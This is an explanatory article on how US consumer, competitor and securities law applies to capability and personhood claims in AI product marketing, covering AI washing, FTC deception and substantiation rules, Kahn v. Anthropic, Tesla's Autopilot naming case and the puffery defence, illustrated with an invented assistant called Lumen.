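# Regulating capability and personhood claims in the marketing of AI products

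## Claims about AI products and the laws that reach them

Companies describe their artificial intelligence (AI) products in advertisements, app-store listings, launch posts and investor presentations, and two kinds of claim in these descriptions raise most of the legal questions. A capability claim is a statement about what an AI product can do or how well it does it. A personhood claim is a statement or suggestion that the product is human, has feelings or consciousness, or holds a human role such as friend or therapist. Most of the American law that applies to these claims is older than the products. The Federal Trade Commission Act dates from 1914, the main securities statutes from the 1930s, and the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue over a rival's advertising, from 1946. Legislatures have started to add rules on what a chatbot may say about itself, but exaggerated claims about what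 an AI product can do usually still fall under the same laws as exaggerated claims about other products.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reviewed 283 reported failures of AI and data-driven systems from 2012 to 2021 and argued that policymakers had overlooked the basic question of whether the products work at all. They thought the legal position was easier than people suppose, because ordinary consumer law already covers complaints that a product does not work. They are right about any claim that someone can test. Their argument helps less with claims that a program understands its users or cares about them, because people disagree about what would count as the product failing.

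### Five kinds of claim

Much of the marketing in any launch is general praise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 page for business customers, is headed "The world's best model for complex work". Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nobody can test whether a model is "best" for complex work until someone decides which work counts as complex and how to score it.

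Some AI marketing applies mental verbs, such as "understands", "reasons" and "thinks", to machines. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* describes the model as "built to grasp depth and nuance" and says that AI has moved on from reading text and images to "reading the room". *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, promises "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". A buyer could take that phrase to mean that the model more often does what the user wanted, which testers can measure, or that something in the machine grasps the user's purpose, which testers have no agreed way to measure.

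Claims of measured performance give a figure from a test. On its business page OpenAI reported that Astra "produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol", its earlier model, and 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1, from its rival Anthropic. The figures come from an internal benchmark of difficult office situations involving risks such as exposing confidential information or deleting data. This claim is far more specific than "best model", and OpenAI must have records that would confirm or refute it. However, outsiders have little way to rerun an internal test, and a relative figure doesn't show how often either model goes wrong.

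Some companies compare a product with a human professional. ScaleFactor, a startup, attracted investors by claiming that its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. Raji and colleagues cite former employees who said that dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand, and customers who received books full of errors. Microsoft, by contrast, had a working system and a study behind its 2018 claim that its Chinese-to-English translation matched human accuracy, but the claim generalized from a narrow test to a whole profession. Outside researchers later found that the system fell short of human translators when the comparison used whole documents, surrounding context or expert translators.

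Personhood claims are most common in the marketing of companion chatbots. The 2024 App Store listing for Luka's *Replika*, a chatbot that users can set up as a friend, mentor or romantic partner, included the words "it genuinely cares about you". The *Replika* page from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, quotes a similar slogan, "The AI companion who cares". It also links to Luka's help page "Is Replika sentient?", which explains how the language model works and why it cannot replace human relationships or therapy. By June 2026 Luka was marketing Replika as "the AI to do life with", which suggests companionship without claiming that the chatbot has feelings.

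### The Lumen advertisement

An invented product makes these differences easier to follow. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant called Lumen and promotes it with five sentences, the last of them addressed to investors:

(A) "The most helpful AI ever made."

(B) "Lumen understands what you mean and reasons through your problem."

(C) "98% accurate on legal questions."

(D) "Lumen cares how your day went."

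(E) "Our own AI handles every case without human help."

Sentence A is general praise, B relies on two mental verbs, C reports a measurement, and D is a personhood claim. E is a capability claim about how the service runs. It matters most to people deciding whether to buy shares, because a company whose software handles every case has very different costs from one that pays staff to do it. None of the five explicitly compares Lumen with a lawyer, but many readers of C will make that comparison, and an advertiser is responsible for what its claims imply as well as what they state.

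### AI washing

If people secretly handle some of Lumen's cases, E is a textbook example of AI washing, which means exaggerating or inventing a product's use of AI or what its AI can do. The term goes back at least to July 2017, when the technology research company Gartner (2017) modelled it on "greenwashing", or exaggerating a product's environmental merits. Gartner counted more than 1,000 vendors that described themselves as AI vendors or said they used AI in their products, and complained that many applied the label "a little too indiscriminately". It objected because buyers could not tell the products apart and were putting off purchases.

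Two years later the complaint had narrowed to deception. Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) applied the term to products that ran on simple statistics or on "hidden people". Its main example was Engineer.ai, which had raised nearly $30 million to automate app design while human developers overseas built the apps. Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, brought the term into securities regulation on 5 December 2023 when he warned public companies against the practice, as the law firm Jones Day reported in *SEC Chair Warns Against "AI Washing"* (2023).

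The term has since picked up a second meaning. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive used it to describe companies that blame unrelated layoffs on AI. Claims about why people lost their jobs raise different questions from claims about a product.

Even in its first meaning, "AI washing" does not name an offence, so anyone who objects to the conduct must still find a law that it breaks. The term also fits some false claims badly. Replika is AI, so if the words "it genuinely cares about you" mislead anyone, they do so by making the AI sound like more than AI.

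### Who can act against a claim

The broadest federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can enforce it. As Raji and colleagues explain, the agency can act against any misleading claim, stated or implied, that would matter to a buyer, without showing that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. It can also challenge a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Section 5 protects business customers as well. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases over AI washing in 2025 and notes that many of the most recent ones concern claims made to other businesses. In several, the FTC also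 charged the vendor that had supplied the misleading sales material. The FTC cannot formally impose fines under Section 5, so it often settles for a long-term order and seeks fines if the company breaks it.

State consumer laws fill part of that gap. Every state prohibits deceptive practices by statute, and many also prohibit unfair ones. State attorneys general enforce these statutes, and in most states a buyer who has lost money can also sue, which Section 5 does not allow. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets individuals ask a court to halt conduct that violates some other law, even one they could not have sued under directly. Protection varies by state, so two people who bought Lumen because of the same sentence may have quite different chances of getting a remedy.

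The Lanham Act, a federal statute best known for its trademark rules, lets a company sue when a rival's false or misleading advertising hurts its sales or reputation. Consumers cannot sue under it, although they benefit when a court orders a false advertisement to stop. The competitor must generally prove that the claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can win by showing that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence for it. The competitor's burden is heavier, but an AI company is unusually well placed to meet it. Unlike an ordinary customer, Anthropic has the motive and the engineers to check a figure like OpenAI's 74.7%.

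The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD), which reviews national advertisements for truth and accuracy, often after a competitor complains. Its decisions do not have the force of law, but they create a public record that Fleischaker says regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers use. Laura Protzmann, a NAD attorney, describes two AI reviews in *AI Washing and the Law*. NAD questioned Google over a promotion for its Gemini assistant that implied smoother real-time performance than the product might consistently deliver. It also questioned Microsoft over productivity claims for its Copilot assistant that relied on users' perceptions instead of objective data. A company that satisfies NAD may still face action from the FTC, which says in its policy statement on advertising substantiation that it will judge each case independently, whatever NAD decided.

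Securities law protects investors, including those who will never use the product. The SEC enforces it against companies that raise money from the public and firms that manage or trade investments, and investors who lose money can also sue. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a talk at Yale Law School, Gensler (2024) said that a company raising public money must be truthful about its use of AI, and that its claims about its prospects should have a reasonable basis that it discloses to investors. He also noted that many of the main anti-fraud provisions require some form of intent, or at least negligence. A claim can therefore violate Section 5 without being securities fraud. The reverse also happens, when a company misleads its shareholders about something its customers never hear of.

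These routes overlap. If Lumen's maker put sentence E on its sales page as well as in its investor presentation, the FTC, a state attorney general, a competitor and the SEC could all challenge it. A dissatisfied customer might also sue for breach of warranty, where damages are usually limited to roughly the price of the product, or for fraud, which is hard to prove. According to the national advertisers' association (ANA, 2024), a company that loses a challenge will most likely have to change its advertisements, and in some cases it will pay damages, penalties or refunds.

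### Why a claim has a date

AI products change so fast that a claim can be false of one year's model and true of a later one. Courts and regulators judge a claim by the facts when the company made it. According to Protzmann, NAD scrutinised Apple for advertising some of its Apple Intelligence features for phones and computers as "Available Now" before it had released them. Releasing them later could not make the earlier advertisements true.

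A factual claim in an advertisement must be true, and the advertiser must already have evidence for it, called substantiation, when making it. The FTC requires a "reasonable basis" before the advertisement runs, and treats the lack of one as a violation of Section 5 in its own right. Suppose Lumen's maker published sentence C in 2023 without testing anything, and a test in 2026 showed that the 2023 model had been 98% accurate. The company would still have broken the rule, though the FTC might decide because of the later test that a case was not worth bringing, or ask for a narrower order. The FTC may also consider later evidence that helps it assess what the company already held in 2023, but it will not accept later evidence as a substitute for a basis the company lacked at the time.

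When the charge is that a claim was false, the date of the evidence does not matter. A tester who ran the old Lumen model in 2026 and found it 80% accurate could use that result against the 2023 advertisement, if the company had kept a copy. The company could not defend the advertisement with a good result from the 2026 model, which is a different product.

The gap between one year's model and the next can be very large. The Next Web (2026) reported on 4 September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model from the same company, scored 13% on an earlier version of the test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Sceptical statements go out of date just as quickly. The title of Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025)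 was fair in October of that year, but only for the models available then.

An advertiser has to keep its claims current as its competitors' products and its own change. A superlative such as "most accurate" can become false when a competitor releases something better. A figure can lose its support when the company improves its own product. If Lumen's maker replaces the underlying model and leaves "98% accurate" on its website, the old test is evidence about a product it no longer sells.

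## Working out what an advertisement says

An advertiser that must have evidence for a claim when it publishes an advertisement needs to know what the advertisement claims. In its policy statement on food advertising, the FTC makes identifying an advertisement's representations the first step in any deception analysis. Companies can easily get this step wrong. For example, Lumen's maker might test its assistant on a set of legal questions, publish "98% accurate" in good faith, and then have to defend a claim it never tested, such as that customers don't need a lawyer.

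### The deception test

The FTC still applies the test from its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception. An advertisement is deceptive under Section 5 if it contains a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.

An omission counts when the missing fact would change how the buyer understands the rest of the advertisement. The FTC also takes the view that a company, just by offering a product for sale, implies that the product can do its job. A company that sells an assistant for legal questions has therefore made a claim about the assistant's legal abilities before it publishes any figures.

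The FTC judges an advertisement by how reasonable consumers would read it, so advertisers aren't responsible for silly readings. In its stock example, from a 1963 case, a baker in Ohio does not deceive customers by selling "Danish pastry", even though a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark. The agency only needs to show that a significant minority of reasonable consumers would be misled. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. When a company aims at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would read the advertisement. Someone facing eviction may read "98% accurate on legal questions" more hopefully than a law professor would.

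A claim is material if it would probably affect what a buyer does or decides about the product. The FTC (2016) repeated this definition in its statement on advertisements disguised as other content. The agency presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if the company meant to imply it, or if it concerns a central matter such as performance or safety. It has promised to take special care before finding any other implied claim material. Most capability claims concern performance, so AI companies will seldom succeed in arguing that they are immaterial.

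### Stated and implied claims

The words of an express claim settle its meaning. To identify implied claims, the FTC considers the whole advertisement, including its pictures and the order of its sentences, as well as the kind of transaction. If an implied claim is clear enough, the agency can rely on its own reading. Otherwise it needs outside evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement, such as a survey. Three cases, none of them about software, illustrate when the agency needs that evidence.

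In *Thompson Medical* (1984), the FTC found that advertising for Aspercreme, an arthritis rub that contained no aspirin, implied that it contained aspirin. The FTC also laid down a rule it still follows. If it cannot conclude with confidence from the advertisement alone that a reading is reasonable, it requires outside evidence before finding that the advertisement makes that claim.

Kraft advertised that each of its processed cheese slices contained five ounces of milk, in commercials that stressed children's need for calcium. Each slice was made from five ounces of milk, but processing destroyed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC concluded, without relying on a survey, that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as the milk. Kraft argued that the agency should have had to prove this with consumer evidence, partly because guesswork by regulators could scare companies out of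 making truthful statements. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1992, ruling that the FTC can rely on its own analysis when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement.

*ECM BioFilms* (2017) was a dispute over how quickly consumers expect "biodegradable" plastic to break down. ECM sold an additive that supposedly made plastic biodegradable. The word doesn't specify a time, so the FTC used consumer surveys to show that a significant minority expected the plastic to break down within five years. Another appeals court upheld the finding.

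Many words in AI advertising, such as "agent", "autonomous" and "expert-level", are like "biodegradable" in that they suggest a standard without stating it, and buyers' ideas of what they mean have changed along with the products. Regulators could reasonably trust their own sense of how parents connect milk with calcium, but they have much less reason to trust it on what a small-business owner expects of an "autonomous" bookkeeping agent. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, objects on related grounds to an FTC proposal on AI accuracy. The agency had read a single industry-wide implied promise into slogans from several companies, including "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed argues that it would need copy tests, surveys or consumer testimony for each company and each representation. That seems right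 for slogans, but the argument should be of little help to a company whose advertisement includes a number.

A copy test is a survey of this kind. Researchers show the advertisement to people in the target market, ask open-ended questions about what they took from it, and then ask about the disputed message. A control group sees a version without the disputed element. Suppose 40% of those who read "98% accurate on legal questions" say that Lumen can replace a lawyer, and 25% say so after reading a version with the figure removed. The figure accounts for 15 percentage points, and the rest comes from what people already believed about AI. Without the control group, the researchers would attribute all 40 points to the advertiser.

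### When fine print helps

Advertisers often try to correct a misleading message with a disclaimer. Sayyed criticises much of the FTC's proposal but accepts its account of disclaimers as settled law. Under that account, fine print does not undo a prominent impression to the contrary, a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate, and a qualification must be clear, conspicuous and strong enough to change the expectation it is meant to correct.

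In later versions of its advertisements, Kraft added a footnote stating that a slice had 70% of the calcium of five ounces of milk. The footnote was accurate, but the FTC still found the advertisements misleading because it thought viewers would miss the note or fail to connect it with the main message, and the court accepted that.

A qualifying note is more likely to work when it narrows a claim than when it contradicts it. If Lumen's maker printed "on 500 multiple-choice questions about US contract law" directly under "98% accurate on legal questions", in type of similar size, most readers would understand the claim more narrowly and more accurately. Printing "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of the page would do almost nothing, because readers who see "98%" already expect some mistakes and would not learn from the note which legal questions the company tested.

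### Kahn v. Anthropic

A federal court in California applied much the same reasoning to an AI subscription on 6 November 2026. Anthropic sold its Claude assistant to individuals in three paid tiers, called Pro, Max 5x and Max 20x, and invited them to choose "5x or 20x more usage than Pro". The phrase did not specify a period of time. Anthropic limited usage both per five-hour session and per week. Max subscribers got five or 20 times as much usage as Pro subscribers in each session, but their weekly limits were not five or 20 times as high.

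The plaintiffs, Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith, calculated the weekly difference from Anthropic's figures. According to Kahn's original filing, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026), the company emailed subscribers in July 2025 to tell them how many hours a week most of them could expect with its Sonnet 4 model.

| Plan | Monthly price | Expected weekly hours of Sonnet 4 | Multiple of Pro | Hours if the advertised multiple applied weekly |
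|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17–20 | 40–80 | 1 | 40–80 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 3.5 | 200–400 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 6 | 800–1,600 |

The missing unit also affected the "Save 50%" label that Anthropic's sign-up page put beside the 20x plan. If the multiples held over the month, a subscriber paid $10 for each Pro-sized allowance on the 20x plan and $20 on the 5x plan, which is a 50% saving. By the plaintiffs' weekly figures, the same allowance cost more on the 20x plan, at about $33 compared with $29 on the 5x plan.

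These figures come from estimates for typical users at one date and cover only one model. For Opus 4, a more powerful model, Anthropic gave Pro subscribers no figure, so the complaint's estimate that Max 20x provided six to eight times Pro's usage depends on an assumed one.

Anthropic argued that the plan terms clearly referred to extra use per session, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). On one of the main sales pages, an asterisk after "more usage" led to a note at the foot of the page. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) reports that the note disclosed only that usage limits existed, and the original complaint quotes it as "Usage limits apply." A buyer who followed the link reached a page of tips on managing usage, and from there an article on the Max plan that mentioned sessions but, the complaint alleges, did not define them. Constantin's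 *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse was not persuaded by Anthropic's argument, noting that the explanation of the per-session limit was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages".

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, Tse reasoned that customers pay monthly and could therefore plausibly expect five or 20 times more usage each month. He applied the reasonable-consumer test of California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which is whether a significant portion of the public, or of the customers a company targets, could be misled while acting reasonably. He also rejected Anthropic's argument that its subscriptions were neither goods nor services and so fell outside the act, a ruling relevant to other AI companies that sell subscriptions to consumers in California.

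Tse let Smith's claim under the act go forward, along with the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. He dismissed Kahn's claim under the same act because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Tse also dismissed the claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, and a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend all the dismissed claims. Because Tse had found the wording plausibly misleading, the dismissals do not show that it was lawful.

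The ruling also does not establish that Anthropic deceived anyone. It is a ruling on the pleadings. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decides whether the case can go on. Under the appeals court decisions that Tse followed, a court should dismiss a case like this for lack of deception only when the advertisement itself makes deception impossible to prove, which is rare. Anthropic can still dispute the weekly figures and produce a survey of what its customers understood.

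Anthropic has a respectable argument. Many people upgrade from Pro because they keep running into the session limit, and they may well take "more usage" to mean longer sessions. But Anthropic launched Max in April 2025 and announced the weekly limits that July. Before the weekly limits, five times more usage per session came much closer to five times more overall. Kahn upgraded in 2026, after the limits had changed what the slogan implied.

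The case also bears on how well the market can correct such claims. The FTC looks closely before it sues over products that are inexpensive, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, and Sayyed thinks many AI services fit that description. Usage allowances fit it poorly because they are hard to evaluate. Anthropic emailed each subscriber the hours for their own plan only, so nobody could work out the multiple from their own email.

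Radar Digital reported that Anthropic has since replaced Max 20x with a $200 plan called Ultra, which it advertises as ten times Pro's weekly capacity, and now presents the $100 plan as five times Pro's capacity both per session and per week. Stating the time period addresses the main objection to the old wording. The plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend their complaint, and if they did not, Anthropic must respond to the existing one by 16 December.

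### Product names as claims

A product's name can also be a claim, as Aspercreme's was. Buyers come across the name far more often than any footnote, and they repeat it to each other without the footnote. The leading recent example is California's case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which the company used for driver-assistance features that require a human to watch the road.

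California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla in 2022. It alleged that the names of Tesla's features and the marketing copy conveyed to buyers that the cars could drive themselves. Tesla had published a disclaimer that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the names and did not correct the impression they gave.

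In December 2025 an administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate, sided with the DMV and found Tesla's marketing misleading. The judge reasoned that a reasonable buyer would take "Full Self-Driving Capability" to mean that the car could travel safely without the driver's constant attention, which it could not. Tesla objected publicly that no customer had complained. That would matter a lot in a lawsuit for damages, but the DMV, like the FTC, did not have to identify a victim.

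The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already renamed the more advanced feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licence. Tesla went to court the same month to overturn the finding that it had advertised falsely.

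"Supervised" is an unusually good disclaimer because it is part of the name and appears wherever the name does. It is still awkward, since a car that needs supervision is not fully self-driving in the ordinary sense of the words. Since 2023, California law has barred carmakers from naming a partial driving feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car is autonomous. No comparable general rule covers the names of AI assistants, so a challenge to a name such as "AI Lawyer" has to rely on the ordinary deception test.

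### Listing the messages in the Lumen advertisement

Anyone reviewing an advertisement, whether for the company or against it, can work through it in this order:

1. Gather everything the buyer sees before paying, including the product name, pictures, price labels and notes, and write down the date and the intended audience.
2. Rewrite each express claim as a full sentence and fill in what the advertiser left out: which version, what task, compared with what, over what period.
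3. Add the further messages that a sensible member of the audience might take from the words, the name, or two sentences read together.
4. Look for facts that would change a message if the buyer knew them.
5. Count a disclaimer only if the buyer would notice it and it supplies the missing fact.
6. Mark each implied message as clear from the advertisement or as needing a survey.

Lumen's name is Latin for "light" and makes no specific claim about the product. Calling the product "Lumen Counsel" would add a claim to every page. Interpretations of the five sentences follow.

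| Sentence | Stated message | Further messages a reader may take | Clear without a survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The most helpful AI ever made." | Lumen is more helpful than every other AI | It beat its rivals in some comparison | Doubtful |
| B. "Lumen understands what you mean and reasons through your problem." | Lumen grasps the user's meaning and works through the problem | It copes with badly worded requests; its answers follow from its reasoning; it has something like a mind | The message about badly worded requests, probably; the one about a mind, no |
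| C. "98% accurate on legal questions." | Lumen gets 98 of every 100 legal questions right | The figure covers the current version, and questions like the reader's, under the reader's own state law; Lumen can stand in for a lawyer | All but the message about lawyers, probably |
| D. "Lumen cares how your day went." | Lumen has concern for the user | It asks about the user's day and remembers the answer; it has feelings; a person is involved | The message about asking, probably; the others, no |
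| E. "Our own AI handles every case without human help." | The company built the AI; it handles every case; no person assists | Costs will stay low as the number of customers grows | Yes, for investors |

Sentence E contains three express claims, and only the last would be easy for a company to check. If Lumen runs on a model licensed from a larger laboratory, "our own" may be false even though no employee ever handles a case.

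The sentences convey more together than separately. Next to C, the word "reasons" in B sounds more like legal reasoning, and readers who might have dismissed the word alone can now connect it to a percentage. C and E together imply that the software reached 98% by itself. If employees corrected the answers before the company scored them, C misleads anyone who takes the figure as a measure of the software, and E makes it hard to deny that C invites that reading.

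D and E work in the opposite direction. Anyone who reads E knows that no person is asking how their day went, so they can rule out one possible misreading of D. But the company wrote E for investors, and a lonely customer who sees only D won't see the correction.

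## Telling a factual claim from puffery

Some messages on a reviewer's list need no evidence because the law treats them as puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that a reasonable buyer would not rely on it. Many AI companies could use this defence, since they call their products the best, the smartest or the most advanced. It protects less than they may hope, mainly because a boast can lose its protection when a figure appears beside it.

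### Where the defence comes from

The classic American statement of the rule comes from a dispute between Vulcan Metals and Simmons. Vulcan bought a vacuum-cleaner business from Simmons, including the machines, tools and patents, and then accused Simmons of deceit. It objected both to general praise of what the cleaner could do and to an assurance that nobody had ever offered the machine for sale, when agents in several western states had sold a few dozen.

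In *Vulcan Metals Co. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918), Judge Learned Hand held that a seller's praise for its vacuum cleaners could not support a claim for deceit, even if the seller knew the praise was false, because there are "some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously". He treated the seller's assurance that it had never tried to sell the machines as a statement of fact, and sent that claim back for trial.

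Hand's reasoning is narrower than that famous line. He thought the usual contrast between opinion and fact deserved criticism, since a seller who gives an opinion he does not hold is lying about a fact. He gave great weight to whether buyer and seller stood "on an equality". A chemist's opinion of a compound means something different to a layman than to another chemist who can examine it. Hand treated the parties as equals because Vulcan had had every chance to test the cleaner before taking over a whole business. But he said that between a manufacturer and a customer "it may not be so". Most AI advertising is by manufacturers to their customers, the case Hand left open.

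Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC generally does not pursue exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand, or subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell. An opinion can still break the law if the speaker does not hold it, if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or grounds, or if consumers reasonably hear it as a statement of fact.

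An exaggerated claim is not automatically puffery. Jay Norris sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that the phrase was puffery. The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely, but it ruled against the company in 1978 because the phrase appeared alongside other grossly exaggerated claims and made buyers more likely to believe that this antenna was better than others.

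### The pizza slogan

Courts consider whether a claim is specific, whether it can be measured, and the context in which it appears. The decision in *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), a Lanham Act case between two restaurant chains, depended on all three. Judge E. Grady Jolly, writing for a federal appeals court, described two forms of puffery: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on it, and a general claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion. The word "justified" lets a judge decide how buyers ought to react without evidence from actual buyers.

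Papa John's had used the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." since 1995. Jolly held that the slogan on its own was opinion, because "better" cannot be measured when applied to food. He cited a 1994 ruling that had treated "the most advanced home gaming system in the universe" the same way.

Papa John's then ran advertisements that compared ingredients and closed with the slogan. The company said it made its sauce from fresh tomatoes while competitors used remanufactured paste, and its dough with filtered water while the "biggest chain" used "whatever comes out of the tap". Pizza Hut did not dispute these facts but argued that they made no difference to the pizza, because the two sauces were almost identical by the time they went on the dough and people in taste tests could not tell fresh dough from frozen. Jolly agreed that the comparisons had defined "better". Viewers would now understand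 that the tomatoes, dough and water made the pizza better, and the jury had enough evidence to find that misleading.

Papa John's still won, because a competitor challenging an advertisement that is literally true but misleading must produce evidence that the misleading message would affect purchases, and the court accepted none from Pizza Hut. Pizza Hut pointed to a Papa John's tracking study in which 48% of respondents believed the chain had better ingredients than other national chains, but the study could not separate the effect of the advertising from the effect of having eaten the pizza. Jolly also found the misleading comparisons in only 31 of the 278 advertisements at issue, and no evidence that they had made the slogan misleading in the others. The appeals court overturned the trial court's permanent ban on the slogan and its award of $467,619.75.

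Pizza Hut's loss should give AI companies little reassurance, because the FTC presumes that performance claims are material and would not have needed the evidence of materiality that Pizza Hut lacked.

NAD draws the same distinction. In a case decided in July 2026 and described in Loeb & Loeb's *Puffery or Not?* (2026), the skincare company Beiersdorf challenged a rival's slogan, "World's Best Smelling Sunscreen", arguing that it needed support from sensory tests. NAD thought reasonable consumers would not expect the advertiser to have compared every sunscreen in the world, so it found the slogan to be puffery when it stood alone, for example on signs. On the rival's website, the slogan appeared with "4.8/5.0" and "13,457 Reviews". NAD said buyers might think these reviews proved a general preference, and it recommended changing the page.

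### Whether buyers discount boasts

Judges justify the puffery defence by saying that buyers ignore puffery. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, objects that courts neither require nor allow evidence of this, and that sellers behave as if the opposite were true. In 1977 the FTC ordered the sugar company C&H not to call its product "superior" to other granulated sugar without evidence. In 1995 C&H won permission to use lines such as "C&H tastes best", on the ground that competitors were free to make similar boasts and it was being harmed because it could not. Tushnet reasons that if C&H needed puffery to compete, puffery was changing what people bought.

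The sugar case shows that boasts sell, but a boast can sell without anyone believing it. Hand had already noticed that sales talk could "induce a compliant temper in the buyer" by some subtler process than belief. *Puffery as Occlusion*, by Bao, Dukes and Xiao, models this possibility by treating puffery as pure noise. In the model, puffery affects purchases if and only if the buyer has limited attention and already leans towards the seller's product. Presumably the boast takes up some of the attention that such a buyer might have given to reasons for choosing something else. A law against deception does little to protect this buyer, who has not come to believe anything false.

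The FTC has stronger evidence, which shows that vague words can produce specific beliefs. For its Green Guides, which advise companies on environmental marketing, it studied how consumers understood unqualified claims that a product was "green" or "eco-friendly". Tushnet reports that 61% took them to mean that the product was made from recycled materials, 53% that it was biodegradable, 45% that it was non-toxic and 27% that it had no negative environmental impact. She says almost any court would act if a claim deceived 25% of consumers after subtracting the control group's rate. Many people took several meanings from these claims, and the FTC concluded that companies could hardly have evidence for all of them. It advised companies not to make such claims without qualification. The figures cover what people understood, but don't show whether anyone bought a product because of it.

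The critics disagree about the remedy. Tushnet would have judges stop guessing about consumers and ask whether a court can determine if the message is true. Suppose an insurer promises to save its customers a million dollars. Nobody expects the million, but a court can find out whether many people expect to save a significant amount, and whether customers actually save that much. The law professor David Hoffman goes further in *The Best Puffery Article Ever* (2006). He thinks legal authorities cannot satisfactorily separate harmful from harmless puffery, so the law should presume sellers liable for exaggerated, vague boasts and let them decide whether a boast is worth the risk.

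Sellers have a serious reply. Jolly quoted an earlier decision in which his court credited "the brag in advertising" with bringing products to households they would never otherwise have reached, and warned that the industry would have to shut down if every advertising statement counted as fact. In 1995 the free-market Mises Institute published an attack on a proposal to make it easier to sue over puffery under state commercial law. It predicted costly litigation against nearly every firm in America over claims that "no one out of diapers takes literally".

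The warning about litigation is a good argument against Hoffman's presumption, which would apply to a café advertising the best coffee in town as well as to the largest software companies. It is a much weaker argument against Tushnet's test, under which the café faces no legal risk unless its customers take away a message that a court could check.

### Vague words in AI advertising

Few rulings so far address AI slogans directly. National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026) identifies only one NAD decision from 2025 that tested both the support for an "AI-powered" claim and what the advertising implied. Decisions on similar wording give a fair idea of where the line between puffery and factual claims falls. Mon's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* describes three in which NAD treated soft, reassuring language as a claim that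 needed support.

| Words | Product | Outcome at NAD | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "always know", "automatically recognizes" | Smart refrigerator | The maker agreed to drop the words | The AI recognised 37 foods, only in the main compartment, and only unpackaged or in clear containers |
| "rest easy" and a promise about children's safety | AI baby monitor | NAD recommended dropping the safety language | Parents could think the monitor itself kept a child safe; the tests had small samples and no documented method |
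| "seamlessly" | Microsoft Copilot | NAD recommended disclosing important limits | The word suggested uninterrupted work across applications, but some tasks needed manual steps |

"Seamlessly" can be a factual claim, even though it looks like filler. Nobody can measure seamlessness in the abstract, but when the word describes how software moves between applications, a buyer would expect few manual steps, and anyone can count those.

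"Smart" and "intelligent" are harder to classify than "AI-powered". Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) explains that "AI-powered" is literally false if a product contains no AI, so a court can presume that it deceived people. It describes "smart", "intelligent" and "adaptive" as ambiguous, so a competitor will typically need a consumer survey to show what buyers took them to mean. This doesn't make the words puffery, since a company could still lose if the survey showed that they misled buyers.

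The 1994 ruling on the games console gives some support for treating "most advanced" as puffery, though the words "in the universe" surely contributed to that result. An AI company's claim to offer "our most advanced model" is easier to check because it compares only the company's own products. Claims that a product is "human-like" also vary in how easily they can be checked. Researchers could test a "human-like voice" by asking listeners whether they were hearing a person, but there is no obvious test for "human-like judgement".

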